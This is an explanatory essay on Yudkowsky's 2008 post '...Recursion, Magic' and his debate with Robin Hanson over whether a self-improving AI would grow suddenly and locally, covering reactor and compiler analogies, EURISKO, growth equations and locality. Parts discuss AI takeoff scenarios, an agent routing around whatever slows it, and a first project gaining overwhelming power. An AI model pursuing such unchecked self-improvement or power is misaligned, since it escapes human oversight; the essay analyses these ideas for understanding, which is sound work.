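# Yudkowsky's "...Recursion, Magic" (2008) and the case that AI growth will break from past growth

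## What is the post, and what was it arguing about?

"...Recursion, Magic" is a short blog post about artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 25 November 2008. It gives the last two of his five reasons to expect that a mind able to improve itself would advance in sudden jumps. He calls such a jump a discontinuity, meaning a rise in capability much larger than the preceding trend would suggest. The first three reasons (cascades, cycles and insight) are in a companion post from the day before. Each post is hard to follow without the other, or without the argument that prompted them.

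Yudkowsky was arguing with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had also spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. They were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, which, according to Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*, was then a group blog about the systematic mistakes people make and later became Hanson's own. In November and December 2008 they exchanged posts there about how suddenly AI might arrive. The institute later collected the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). According to LessWrong's overview, also titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated live in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

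A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In this debate, a "foom" is a takeoff that is fast and local, so that one AI far outgrows everything else.

### The dispute

Hanson opened on 12 November with a thought experiment about an imaginary company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself, uses each better tool to build the next, and plans to stay closed until it can burst out and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. Three days later he compared UberTool to AI. Some people feared that a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would do what UberTool planned, and Hanson asked why anyone should believe that story and not the one about tools.

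Hanson forecast the effects of AI from the record of past economic growth. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving mind would not follow that record, because the minds behind past growth could not redesign themselves. His five reasons are part of this reply to Hanson.

Hanson had himself argued a few months earlier, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, that the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, could switch to doubling every week to month. He based this estimate on the size of earlier jumps in growth. But he doubted that a single machine would account for the growth. On 18 November he gave a less than 1% chance that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was over 10%.

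Yudkowsky objected the same day that the method extends trends even when their causes change. Human engineers produced Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, and every data point comes from a period when human brains ran at the same speed. Anyone who extends the curve past the arrival of much faster minds is extending it past a change in what produced it. Yudkowsky claimed only that progress ought to speed up. He didn't say by how much, and thought no number was available. In the comments, Hanson put the probability that his own historical pattern would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half.

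Neither of the two "list" posts gives a timescale. The timescale people usually associate with foom comes from a later post, of 1 December, in Hanson and Yudkowsky, where Yudkowsky defines "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Ten days later he loosened this, writing that his argument would still hold if a foom lasted two years. In the November posts, he was only trying to show why growth might be uneven at all.

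### Cascades

In Yudkowsky's companion post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), a cascade is what happens when one improvement makes different further improvements possible. Farming is one example. Farmers stay in one place and do the same things every year, so their trade became repeatable. Repeatable trade led to debts, debts to records, and records to writing. Surplus food also supported cities, and cities supported people who could spend their whole working lives on one subject. Yudkowsky thinks this cascade is why human history sped up after agriculture.

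A cascade can happen without any increase in the pressure driving it. Yudkowsky tells a similar story about the human brain, supposing that natural selection worked at a steady rate throughout. One useful change happened to lie next to another, and so on, and within a few million years our ancestors had far surpassed chimpanzees. Someone looking only at the results would see a sudden break.

Yudkowsky presents his account of brain evolution as a guess, and he counts the step from primate to human as a sample of one, from a process very unlike human thought. He thought it was very difficult to predict which things will cascade. In the comments, Hanson agreed that writing was part of what followed farming but found it implausible as the main cause of faster growth. He thought specialised work was a better candidate, though not a clear one. Cascades therefore explain some past jumps reasonably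 well, but they are of little use for forecasting the next one.

### Cycles, and Fermi's reactor

A cycle is a repeatable process whose output becomes its input, such as a business that reinvests its profits. Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show how a cycle can produce a sudden jump even though it repeats the same process. Much of what he later says about AI uses terms from this example.

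The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the reactor in 1942 in a squash court at the University of Chicago, out of alternating layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, while others split more uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each split atom that split another. For AI, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers.

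If 1,000 atoms split in one generation, then on average 1,000 × k split in the next, and 1,000 × kⁿ after n generations. Everything depends on whether k is below or above 1. Yudkowsky compares 0.9994 with 1.0006, which differ by about a tenth of one percent:

| | k = 0.9994 | k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After 1,155 generations | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| After 10,000 generations | 2 or 3 | about 400,000 |

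In both columns, each generation is almost the same size as the last. But the small differences compound, so the reaction with a shortfall dies out and the one with a surplus grows until something stops it.

Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between layers 56 and 57. On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, his team began to draw out the last control rod, a strip of wood covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium. Each time they moved it, the radiation rose and then levelled off, the first time exactly where Fermi had pointed on the graph. A pile below the threshold behaves this way because stray neutrons keep starting new chains while existing chains die out, and the count settles where the two balance. Even at k = 0.9994, where one initial fission leads to about 1,700 in all, every chain eventually ends. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches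 and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing, which it did. At a k of 1.0006 the intensity doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for fourteen doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000.

Yudkowsky argues that a smooth change in the ingredients can abruptly change how the whole behaves. Anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong.

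At a k of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes, so each generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. The average was that long because some neutrons emerge only after a delay, when the by-products of fission decay. In his post of 3 December, Yudkowsky notes that a mass of plutonium that can sustain its reaction without waiting for those neutrons could double its output in a tenth of a second at the same k. A process grows if k is above 1, but its speed depends on how far above 1 k is and how long each round takes. If each round of software improvement took a month, doubling at a k of 1.0006 would take about 96 years. Showing that an AI had passed the threshold would therefore not be enough to show a foom.

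Yudkowsky warns that the analogy is inexact. Discoveries, unlike fissions, all differ from one another, and there is no common unit for counting them. A programmer cannot keep making the same improvement to the same line of code. Yudkowsky therefore does not expect a self-improving AI to follow the reactor's smooth, calculable curve. He suggests only that, if improvements triggered further improvements very regularly, one could ignore the individual details and ask what the average k was. On 1 December he said that he was using k as a metaphor.

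I think of this as the weakest joint in the analogy, and it is worth being exact about why.

In a reactor, the next fission is no harder than the last, so k stays where Fermi set it. Software improvements may get harder as the easy ones run out, so k could start above 1 and then fall below it. We can't tell from the reactor whether that would happen.

Readers raised a different problem. Tyrrell could not see what in the Fermi story Hanson would dispute, and thought it might even favour Hanson, because Fermi had a tested model and a precise prediction, and Hanson was the one in this debate who claimed to have an established body of theory. Another reader answered that Fermi had a physical mechanism he could check by experiment, while Hanson was drawing a rough line through a few historical events. The same reader added that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either, so the story could show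 only that a sudden threshold was plausible, which seems right.

Yudkowsky had also written that economists study repeatable production and leave the origin of discoveries to others. He withdrew the remark after Hanson and a reader named Jon pointed him to endogenous growth theory, a branch of economics that tries to explain where innovation comes from. He then set out to read about it.

### Insight, and what the second post adds

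In the companion post, an insight is abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Calculus is the standard example. Newton needed it for his work on gravity, but anyone who has learned it can solve a huge number of other problems with far less effort.

For contrast, Yudkowsky imagines creatures that evolve arithmetic piecemeal. They first evolve the ability to add five, then a separate ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on, until the special cases cover nearly everything they meet and learning to add in general no longer gives them an advantage. In his view, evolution mostly works like this, through small changes to what already exists. The closest it comes to an insight is something like the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, which could make far more kinds of protein than cells were using when it first evolved.

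A cascade makes the next development possible, while an insight also lets whoever has it understand what makes a solution good and skip much of the search. Insights often lead to other insights, but they don't cycle. Nobody can repeat what Newton did and make calculus twice as powerful, then three times as powerful.

Yudkowsky draws two predictions from this. The first is that programmers with insights into intelligence may gain a sudden advantage over those without them. The second is that an AI's growth should jump when it becomes able to do AI theory, that is, to work out for itself how to improve minds like its own. The first prediction depends on large insights about intelligence remaining to be found, which the example of calculus cannot establish.

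The post of 25 November continues the list with recursion and magic. Yudkowsky uses "recursion" to mean that a mind improves the machinery that produces its improvements. The earlier examples lack this, since farmers invented writing and Newton invented calculus without any change to their brains. "Magic" means feats that a less capable mind could not have foreseen or thought possible. In the post's last line, Yudkowsky describes the list of five as current and "somewhat ad hoc". On 1 December he added two more sources of uneven growth: some parts of a problem are easier than others, and an AI might suddenly come upon a large store of resources, such as computing power.

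## How are recursion and magic supposed to break the trend?

Yudkowsky considers recursion the hardest item on his list to argue about, because there are plenty of historical examples of cascades and cycles, but nobody has much experience of redesigning their own brain. So he works through three cases that come close: a compiler, a program called EURISKO and the computer mouse. None of them led to runaway self-improvement, and he bases his argument on the reasons they didn't.

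### A compiler run on itself

A compiler translates human-readable programs into instructions a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also makes those instructions run faster. Programmers can write an optimising compiler in the language it compiles and then run it on itself. This makes the compiler faster, but repeating the process normally gives no further speedup. Optimisation must not change what a program computes, so the new compiler finishes sooner but applies the same optimisations and produces the same output as the original.

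Yudkowsky allows one exception. Suppose the compiler has so many possible speed-ups to search through that it always runs out of time, and then uses whatever it has found. A faster version would search further in the same time. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and the gain is proportional to the amount of searching (he admits that this is unrealistic), the new compiler finds 1.2 times as much, so the next version is 1.2 × 20% = 24% faster than the original. The one after that is 1.24 × 20% = 24.8% faster. With further passes, the total gain approaches 25% but never exceeds it.

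Each extra gain is a fifth of the one before, so k, the multiplication factor from the reactor example, is 0.2. The final speed, as a multiple of the original, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1/(1 − k), as long as k is below 1.

To see why, call the sum S. Multiplying S by k gives the same series without its first term, so S − kS = 1. With k = 0.2, S is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Other values of k give very different results:

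| Speed relative to the original | k = 0.2 | k = 0.9 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 pass | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| After 3 passes | 1.248 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| After 10 passes | 1.25 | 6.9 | 18.5 |
| After 50 passes | 1.25 | 9.95 | about 1,280 |
| Limit | 1.25 | 10 | none |

The example of k = 0.2 obscures how large the gain can be before a process dies out. At k = 0.9, the total gain is tenfold, and the first few passes look much like those of a process that will never stop. An AI that made itself ten times better and then stalled could still matter a great deal.

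Compilers also stall for another reason. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Why AI May Not FOOM* points out that a program running at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. That limit applies to doing a fixed job faster. A program that could change what it computes, and so how well it thinks, might have much more room to improve.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, built such a program, EURISKO, in the 1980s. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had made. EURISKO worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some designed things, such as fleets of spaceships for the war game Traveller. Others proposed new heuristics and could operate on any heuristic, including themselves. For instance, EURISKO started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close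 to extremes". According to Lenat, most of the conceptual effort went into finding a way to write heuristics down so that changing one might improve it rather than always break it.

EURISKO became champion at the game Traveller without having played a human, and Lenat also used it to design computer chips. It could rewrite the rules by which it rewrote its rules, which neither people nor natural selection can do. If recursion alone were enough, EURISKO should have kept improving faster and faster. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and its progress stalled even though Lenat helped prune its heuristics.

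Yudkowsky thinks EURISKO stalled because it lacked insight. Its changes were either blind, like mutations, or came from simple rules. Nothing in the program represented why a good heuristic was good, so it had to search without guidance through far too many possible changes.

Lenat himself concluded instead that AI researchers overrate architecture, and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson defends this view in Hanson and Yudkowsky. It led Lenat to start Cyc, a project to enter knowledge by hand until a system could read and learn for itself. Hanson thought that Yudkowsky, who rated EURISKO highly, should take its builder's conclusion seriously. If Lenat was right, a foom from better architecture is less likely. Yudkowsky replied that almost everything in Cyc was fake knowledge, because very little of what it could do would survive if its English words were replaced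 with random symbols. Hanson answered that the same swap would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation.

EURISKO's stall can't settle whether insight or knowledge was the bottleneck, because the program was short of both and nobody ran a version with plenty of one and little of the other. It does show that access to its own rules, including the rules for changing rules, isn't enough to keep a program improving.

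### Engelbart's mouse

Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whom Hanson had put forward as the nearest thing to a real UberTool, had the opposite problem. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, and his team used its own tools to build better ones. In 1968 they showed an audience of a thousand the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed.

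Yudkowsky thinks this was because k was below 1. A computer might give its user a 10% advantage on some problems, including some problems about computers, but a mouse can't design a better mouse by itself. Hanson thought 10% was absurdly low. Yudkowsky said he was counting only the improvement that goes back into making better tools, which excludes most office work. He also doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

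Then he asks the reader to imagine a mouse that adds one point to its user's IQ with every click. The difference is in where the improvement lands. Yudkowsky lists five levels, starting with the process that shapes all the others:

1. whatever designs the mind, which for humans is evolution;
2. the mind's own algorithms;
3. methods for finding things out, such as science;
4. knowledge, such as how gravity works;
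5. particular problems, such as building a bridge.

A change near the top affects everything below it. A real mouse helps with the lower levels, while the imaginary one reaches the second.

The imaginary mouse is less recursive than it looks, though, because each click adds a fixed one point, so the user's IQ would rise linearly with the number of clicks. Feedback would begin only when Engelbart used his higher IQ to build a better mouse, such as one that added two points per click. The example doesn't show how much one rise in ability helps produce the next, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

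Recursion requires both access to one's own machinery and the ability to improve it. The compiler and EURISKO had the access but too little ability. Engelbart had the ability but no access to the machinery of his own brain or anyone else's. Yudkowsky wrote the next day that no software had ever turned an average user into an Engelbart, and that doing so would probably mean rewiring the brain. Nothing in the history of economic growth has had both access and ability, but an AI that was good at AI research would. This seems a sound reason to think that past growth is an unreliable guide, though it leaves open how much AI growth would differ.

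### Flatline or foom?

Yudkowsky tried to fill that gap in "Recursive Self-Improvement", his post of 1 December. He imagines asking an AI to write a chess program. The AI writes it and is no better at anything else afterwards. He then imagines asking it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old algorithm in its own thinking, it can swap in the new one and have a better memory for its next task.

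He expresses the change with an equation. A bond pays m dollars a year, and the owner spends the money. After t years the bond has paid out y = mt, which is a straight line. If the owner reinvests each payment, the rate of growth depends on how much has already built up:

dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt), or compound interest.

More generally, recursion turns y = f(t), where progress depends on how much time has passed, into dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made.

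In Yudkowsky's account of history, natural selection put roughly constant pressure on brains, which improved at a steady or slightly increasing pace. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Homo habilis*. Human brains then stayed much the same for ten thousand years, while technology grew exponentially or a little faster. If that technology is used to improve the brain itself, he argues, progress should either fizzle out or explode. Anything in between would need diminishing returns of just the right strength, which he calls a "keyhole".

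The dichotomy is too sharp. His own example, the reinvested bond, neither fizzles nor explodes. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the standard cases, in which capability A grows at a rate proportional to A raised to some power r:

| Power r | How A grows |
|---|---|
| 0 | in a straight line |
| 1/2 | with the square of time |
| 1 | exponentially |
| above 1 | towards infinity at a finite date |

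Only steady exponential growth needs an exact value of r. Every value between 0 and 1 gives growth that never stops but eventually falls behind any exponential, so the middle is a wide range rather than a keyhole. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could solve such equations to describe a real self-improving AI. In a postscript, he also doubted that human knowledge had grown exponentially. The equations illustrate what feedback can do, but his confidence that the middle is narrow comes from his reading of history.

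### Researchers who run on their own chips

Hanson was still unsure what counted as recursion, so Yudkowsky wrote another post, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). In it, someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. Their income rises to $100,500 and stays there. A compiler that optimises itself once gets the same kind of one-time gain. Someone else puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests four-fifths of the interest, so the fund grows by 4% a year for as long as they keep reinvesting. To tell weak feedback from strong, Yudkowsky suggests giving the person $10,000 and seeing whether their earning power keeps rising as a result.

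He applied the same test to the chip-maker Intel, whose engineers used computers to design faster computers. He asked what would happen if they could use only machines from 1998, or if they had sealed ones from 2018. He guessed that it would hardly matter, and that a doubling that took 18 months might take 17 or 19, but he invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

A reader named Jed, who had worked at Intel, replied that faster computers greatly sped up the work, because engineers needed them for simulations and couldn't easily substitute a larger number of slower ones. Jed estimated that computers from ten years ahead would make design cycles hundreds of times faster, though manufacturing might not speed up at all. But the cycles had stayed about the same length, because chips had become hundreds of times more complex and used up the extra computing power. Yudkowsky thanked Jed and said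 he hadn't known how much Intel relied on physical simulation.

Jed's account is awkward for the argument, because he says chip design had strong feedback for decades and progress still stayed steady, as the problems got harder while the tools got better. This is a real case of rising difficulty absorbing large gains, though not a full test of recursion, since the engineers' brains did not improve. It also supports Hanson's complaint that Yudkowsky had no clear line between a "tremendous" effect and a "fractional" one.

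In the same post Yudkowsky imagines that the researchers themselves are software running on the chips they design. Suppose that chip speed grows exponentially with the time researchers spend working. When the chips double in speed, the researchers think twice as fast, so a doubling that took 18 months now takes nine, and the next takes four and a half. The total never passes 36 months. In continuous form, with y as the amount of working time the researchers have experienced,

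dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t),

where C is a constant set by the starting point. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity.

Yudkowsky used this scenario to argue that moving the researchers onto their own chips transforms the growth curve in a way that giving them better desktop computers does not. He called the scenario unrealistic, and physics doesn't allow infinite computation in a finite time. It also covers only faster minds, and he cared more about smarter ones.

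The calculation depends on each round getting shorter without limit. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that if it has any minimum, growth can't reach infinity by a finite date, however much each round adds. Such a minimum seems very likely, because training a model or building a chip factory takes some minimum time. Ord suggests that AI progress might then speed up for a while, settle into a faster exponential and finally level off. People living through it might not care whether growth was heading for infinity or just exponential. Ord notes that if AI merely made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

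### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) later recast recursion as a question about investment. If an AI uses its intelligence to improve its own software or acquire more computing power, how much more intelligence does it gain, and how much further gain does that produce? The paper describes three possible worlds.

In the first, k is below 1. Each linear gain in ability takes exponentially more effort, so millions of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one would. In the second, k is slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the world's work, and the economy eventually doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. The third is the only foom, with k far above 1 and an AI that can reinvest quickly, by rewriting its code or getting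 more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky's evidence is mixed. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating. But better algorithms let a later program, Deep Rybka 3, outscore Deep Blue by about 500 points with a fifth of the computing power. Humans have roughly four times as much cortex as chimpanzees but get far more than four times the benefit from it. In many areas of science, though, exponentially more papers may be producing only constant progress. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no single law of growth and that researchers should work out what drives each of these curves.

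This argument is better and more modest than "flatline or foom". It treats the size of the returns as an open problem, although Yudkowsky still expected them to be large. He also softened his position on locality, or how far the gains stay with one system. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers began sharing their code, and this helped persuade him that a world of many AIs improving together was "not completely unthinkable".

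Yudkowsky also considered how much ability recursion needs. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, through an enormous number of trials. Human computer scientists are much cleverer but can try far fewer designs, and in sixty years they had not set off a foom. An AI whose cleverness fell between the two might manage it by trying many more designs than the scientists can. Or it might do no better than chance, like a mouse trying to redesign mice, and people would have to keep improving it until it could do competent computer science. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that the next new combination of cleverness and computing power would set off a foom, but much more likely that one eventually would.

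### Magic

The last item on the list is an argument from ignorance, and Yudkowsky presents it openly as one. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People have often done what earlier generations thought impossible, or never thought of. Victorians might have predicted flying machines, and a few imagined space travel, but not nanotechnology, which means building things at the scale of molecules.
2. The people who surprised the Victorians had the same kind of brain as the Victorians. A difference in the kind of mind can produce a bigger surprise, as a gun does for a wolf.
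3. Being more capable helps with almost any goal, so a smarter mind will probably look for ways to improve itself.
4. It will find shortcuts that a less capable mind would miss.

So people should give a significant probability to jumps larger than any they can picture.

The second premise is the strongest, since no wolf could have worked out what a gun does from what other wolves do. The first is weaker than it looks. Its example is advanced nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that people were still arguing about whether that was feasible when he wrote. The example therefore shows that people came to imagine more, not that they could do more. He also gives a better example, the transmutation of lead into gold, which physicists did achieve.

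Technology can also develop more slowly than people expect. On 1 December Yudkowsky posted a list of forecasts for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made ten years earlier. Kurzweil had expected people to create most text by speaking, and cars to steer themselves on long journeys along specially equipped roads. Yudkowsky warned readers not to conclude that technology is naturally slow. That is reasonable, but by the same logic the Victorians' failure to foresee nanotechnology doesn't show that technology is naturally fast.

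Past successes also don't show which seemingly impossible thing will happen next. One reader of the post complained that cranks use the same argument to defend whatever they believe. Another thought that forecasters in 1900 would have got some limits right, and quoted the physicist Arthur Eddington's warning that a theory that breaks the second law of thermodynamics has no hope. Yudkowsky himself relied on a physical limit when he ruled out infinite computation.

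A better defence of magic starts from Yudkowsky's observation that a pile of uranium won't push a control rod back out, whereas a rational agent will try to get round whatever is slowing it down. Suppose there are twenty possible ways to improve an AI, and nobody knows how good any of them is. The AI can look for the best and ignore the rest, so uncertainty about the options should raise expectations of what it will achieve. The paper includes "Returns on Unknown Unknowns" among its defences of a fast takeoff, and this argument seems the best reason to take such returns seriously. But it works only if at least one option avoids the obstacle. If every option depends on a slow experiment, having twenty of them doesn't help much. Human engineers can also choose between options, and Kurzweil's forecasts still failed.

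Magic also depends on recursion. It assumes a mind that is already smarter than people, so it can't show that an AI will get that far by improving itself. It can widen the range of outcomes that a sensible person takes seriously, perhaps more on the fast side than the slow, but it gives no date or speed for a takeoff. If someone answers every obstacle by saying that a smarter mind would find a way round it, no evidence could count against their view.

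## How did Hanson answer?

Hanson replied in the comments under the post. He raised an objection about the 10% figure, but his best one was that many innovations add to the list of things people can usefully change, and each addition makes it easier to improve everything else. He therefore asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to mental architecture. He also pointed out that any such innovation might raise the growth rate of the whole economy, yet that rate has very rarely changed.

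Yudkowsky replied with a comment about which improvements people can reinvest in better tools, but he did not answer the question about the word. His post the next day comes closer to an answer. Suppose Engelbart expected cut-and-paste to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of writing consists of fighting the typewriter. The real gain is 2%, because most of the work is thinking up good sentences and arguments, which a word processor doesn't help with. Similarly, a company that creates only 1% of the progress it uses, and becomes 50% more productive, speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%.

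An innovation is more recursive when it speeds up more of the work needed for the next improvement. Hanson was right that being inside the skull doesn't make an innovation special. Yudkowsky could still be right that a change to the mind itself would speed up far more of that work than any tool has. Neither of them had measured how much of the work such changes or tools speed up.

### Growth modes

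Hanson himself thought a new, faster era of growth was perhaps overdue. He saw history as a series of growth modes, long eras in which the economy (or, before there was one, animal life) doubled at a roughly steady rate. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he counts perhaps four switches to a faster mode: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The new modes came with little warning, and farming raised the growth rate about a hundredfold.

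Hanson also expected AI to bring fast growth. He estimated that in the next growth mode the economy would double every week to month, which is 180 to 780 times as fast as today's 15-year doubling. At one doubling a month, the economy would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. He expected the changeover to take a few years at most, and thought still faster modes might follow soon after.

Yudkowsky thought that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category came very close to assuming the conclusion. Farming had not occurred to him when he was thinking about major innovations. The only past event he would compare with a self-improving AI was the origin of life, and he meant only that they were similar in size.

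Hanson had tested Yudkowsky's categories against history in June 2008, five months before the post. He read Yudkowsky as ranking innovations by how deeply they change the process that produces improvements. Natural selection and human culture came at the top, then cells, sex, writing and science, then everything else. On that reading, growth should have jumped most when the top-ranked innovations arrived, but Hanson couldn't see that pattern. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two belonged in the middle rank and none at the top. Humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth by similar factors. Few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming.

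Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict growth rates, which he considered a poor measure of how fast a process finds better designs. For example, a new kind of wolf that burned 10% more energy but hunted 20% better might replace the old kind, and the same territory would then support fewer wolves. He added that changes to the process itself are rare, so ordinary innovations, some of them huge, make up most of the record. Hanson agreed that an innovation's effect depends on much more than its rank.

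If the historical record is too indirect to count against Yudkowsky's theory, as this defence holds, it can't do much to support the theory either. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data. Yudkowsky answered that he needed only a loose fit, because he was asking only whether growth would fall in the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff.

Hanson also concluded in June that the ability to change one's own design doesn't bring the wisdom to change it usefully. Yudkowsky gave much the same diagnosis of EURISKO in November.

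He was also unpersuaded by Yudkowsky's growth equations. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and total growth is still usually a steady exponential. Anyone who picks two of those factors and leaves out diminishing returns can get a curve that goes to infinity. For a foom to happen, Hanson wrote, the loop between the two factors would have to be much stronger than everything holding it back.

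### Untested ideas and distant futures

Hanson and Yudkowsky's underlying disagreement was about method. Hanson thought that theories were far too easy to invent and that people should try new ones on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. Thousands of researchers had spent decades checking the concepts of growth economics against data, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his concepts of "optimization" and "recursion" largely by himself.

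Yudkowsky asked how anyone following this rule could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it reasonably well. That is a large concession if AI is as unprecedented as humans were, but it gives no reason to trust any particular untested theory.

Yudkowsky then looked at what the tested theories contained. One well-known model of innovation treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. If people combine ideas three at a time, N ideas give

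N! / (3! × (N − 3)!)

possible combinations, so 100 ideas give 161,700. The model's conclusion is that the world will always have more ideas than people to explore them. But any model with that feature would fit the data equally well, Yudkowsky argued, so a good fit doesn't show that ideas really come from combining other ideas in threes.

Yudkowsky objected more sharply to Hanson's 1998 paper on economic growth with intelligent machines. In its model, machines made labour cheaper and more plentiful, but as far as Yudkowsky could see, the paper left out minds that think faster than people. Hanson replied that economists start with a single quantity of labour, which covers the number of workers, their hours, their training and their speed. Yudkowsky thought this hid what mattered, since a hundred researchers working for a hundred years can do things that ten thousand working for one year can't.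 Hanson then agreed that a model could reasonably treat speed differently in research. Yudkowsky had the better argument here, because economists may have tested their models thoroughly, but only on workers who all think at about the same speed.

Hanson's "Abstract/Distant Future Bias" came out on 26 November, the day after "...Recursion, Magic", but it doesn't mention the post or any of the five reasons. It discusses an article in *Science* by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope about how people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time, in space or socially. In one experiment, students were more confident that a study would confirm a theory when they expected the study to take place further in the future. In others, people took bigger risks in bets about later events.

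Hanson concluded that people are too confident about the distant future, and too ready to see it as leading to one great conflict with an alien enemy. He thought they neglect the possibility of trillions of odd creatures living ordinary lives and mostly getting along. Yudkowsky objected that a bias towards one picture doesn't make the opposite true, especially when the opposite has so many parts. Hanson had already said in his post that a biased belief could still be correct.

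The research gives some reason to be less confident in any dramatic forecast, including foom. It also gives a reason to doubt Hanson's forecast, which relies on a trend, his growth modes. Liberman and Trope report that distance makes people rely more on the overall trend and less on local departures from it, and Hanson's own post lists trends among the things people trust too much.

### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

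In his post of 7 December, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". Yudkowsky had similarly said six days earlier that most critics objected to the idea that a foom would be fast, while Hanson objected to the idea that it would be local. Both expected machine intelligence to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether one project could leave everyone else behind.

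In Hanson's theory, whether that happens depends mainly on how easily rivals can learn what the leader knows. The first living things had no rivals that could copy them, and chimpanzees couldn't copy humans, so the winners took almost everything. In farming and industry, neighbours could see what worked and imitate it, so the early leaders ended up with much smaller advantages. Hanson also listed shared standards, dependence on suppliers and owning stakes in one another's firms as factors that narrow the gap. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added that recursion and differences in design widen the gap.

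Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a framework but disagreed about whether AIs would be more like farmers or more like separate species. Yudkowsky thought they would be like species. If two AIs see an apple and each forms its own concept of it, whatever they then learn about apples is in effect in two different languages, even if they run the same code. Different designs would make sharing even harder. In 2008 AI developers might share a database of chess games, but nobody bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new program, and Yudkowsky expected improvements to code to be just as hard to trade. An AI clever enough to translate another's improvements would probably be able to do AI research itself, and by then the takeoff would have begun.

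Hanson answered that new technologies usually start in incompatible varieties and then converge. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail once looked like serious options. Commercial developers have strong reasons to adopt common standards, and those who start from scratch rarely beat a group that pools its improvements. Academic AI researchers shared little because they were rewarded for papers, not working systems. This is a good reason to distrust an extrapolation from AI conferences in 2008, though convergence might still come too late to stop an early leader.

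Hanson also argued that people tend to imagine the future as too self-sufficient, with space colonies, factories and software that need almost nothing from outside. In reality, each part of the economy relies on advances made everywhere else. Yudkowsky agreed that this was why Engelbart could never have pulled far ahead. But he thought it could stop being true if factories could build almost anything from raw materials and the researchers were software. In 2008, a laboratory that made a chip 50% faster got news coverage but no immediate advantage, because somebody still had to build a factory to make the chip. If the researchers ran on the chips at 10,000 times human speed, and could remake the chips at once, a lead of 50 minutes would give them almost a year of extra thinking time.

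Both made concessions on this point. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, with no country getting a sudden advantage. Hanson thought that whole-brain emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains, would probably come before hand-written AI, and he doubted that the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. But he accepted that if one group made the last breakthrough when the necessary computers already cost far less than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth and might turn that into military power. Locality would then depend partly on whether computing power or know-how arrived last.

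Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts during the debate, argued that the first team could copy a few loyal experts millions of times and have a workforce more united than any cartel in history. Hanson replied that ordinary methods of control, such as repossessing hardware or checking a worker's record, came nowhere near producing a world dictatorship, and that Shulman needed to explain in detail how one would arise. Shulman said he had such a model but would need several posts to explain it.

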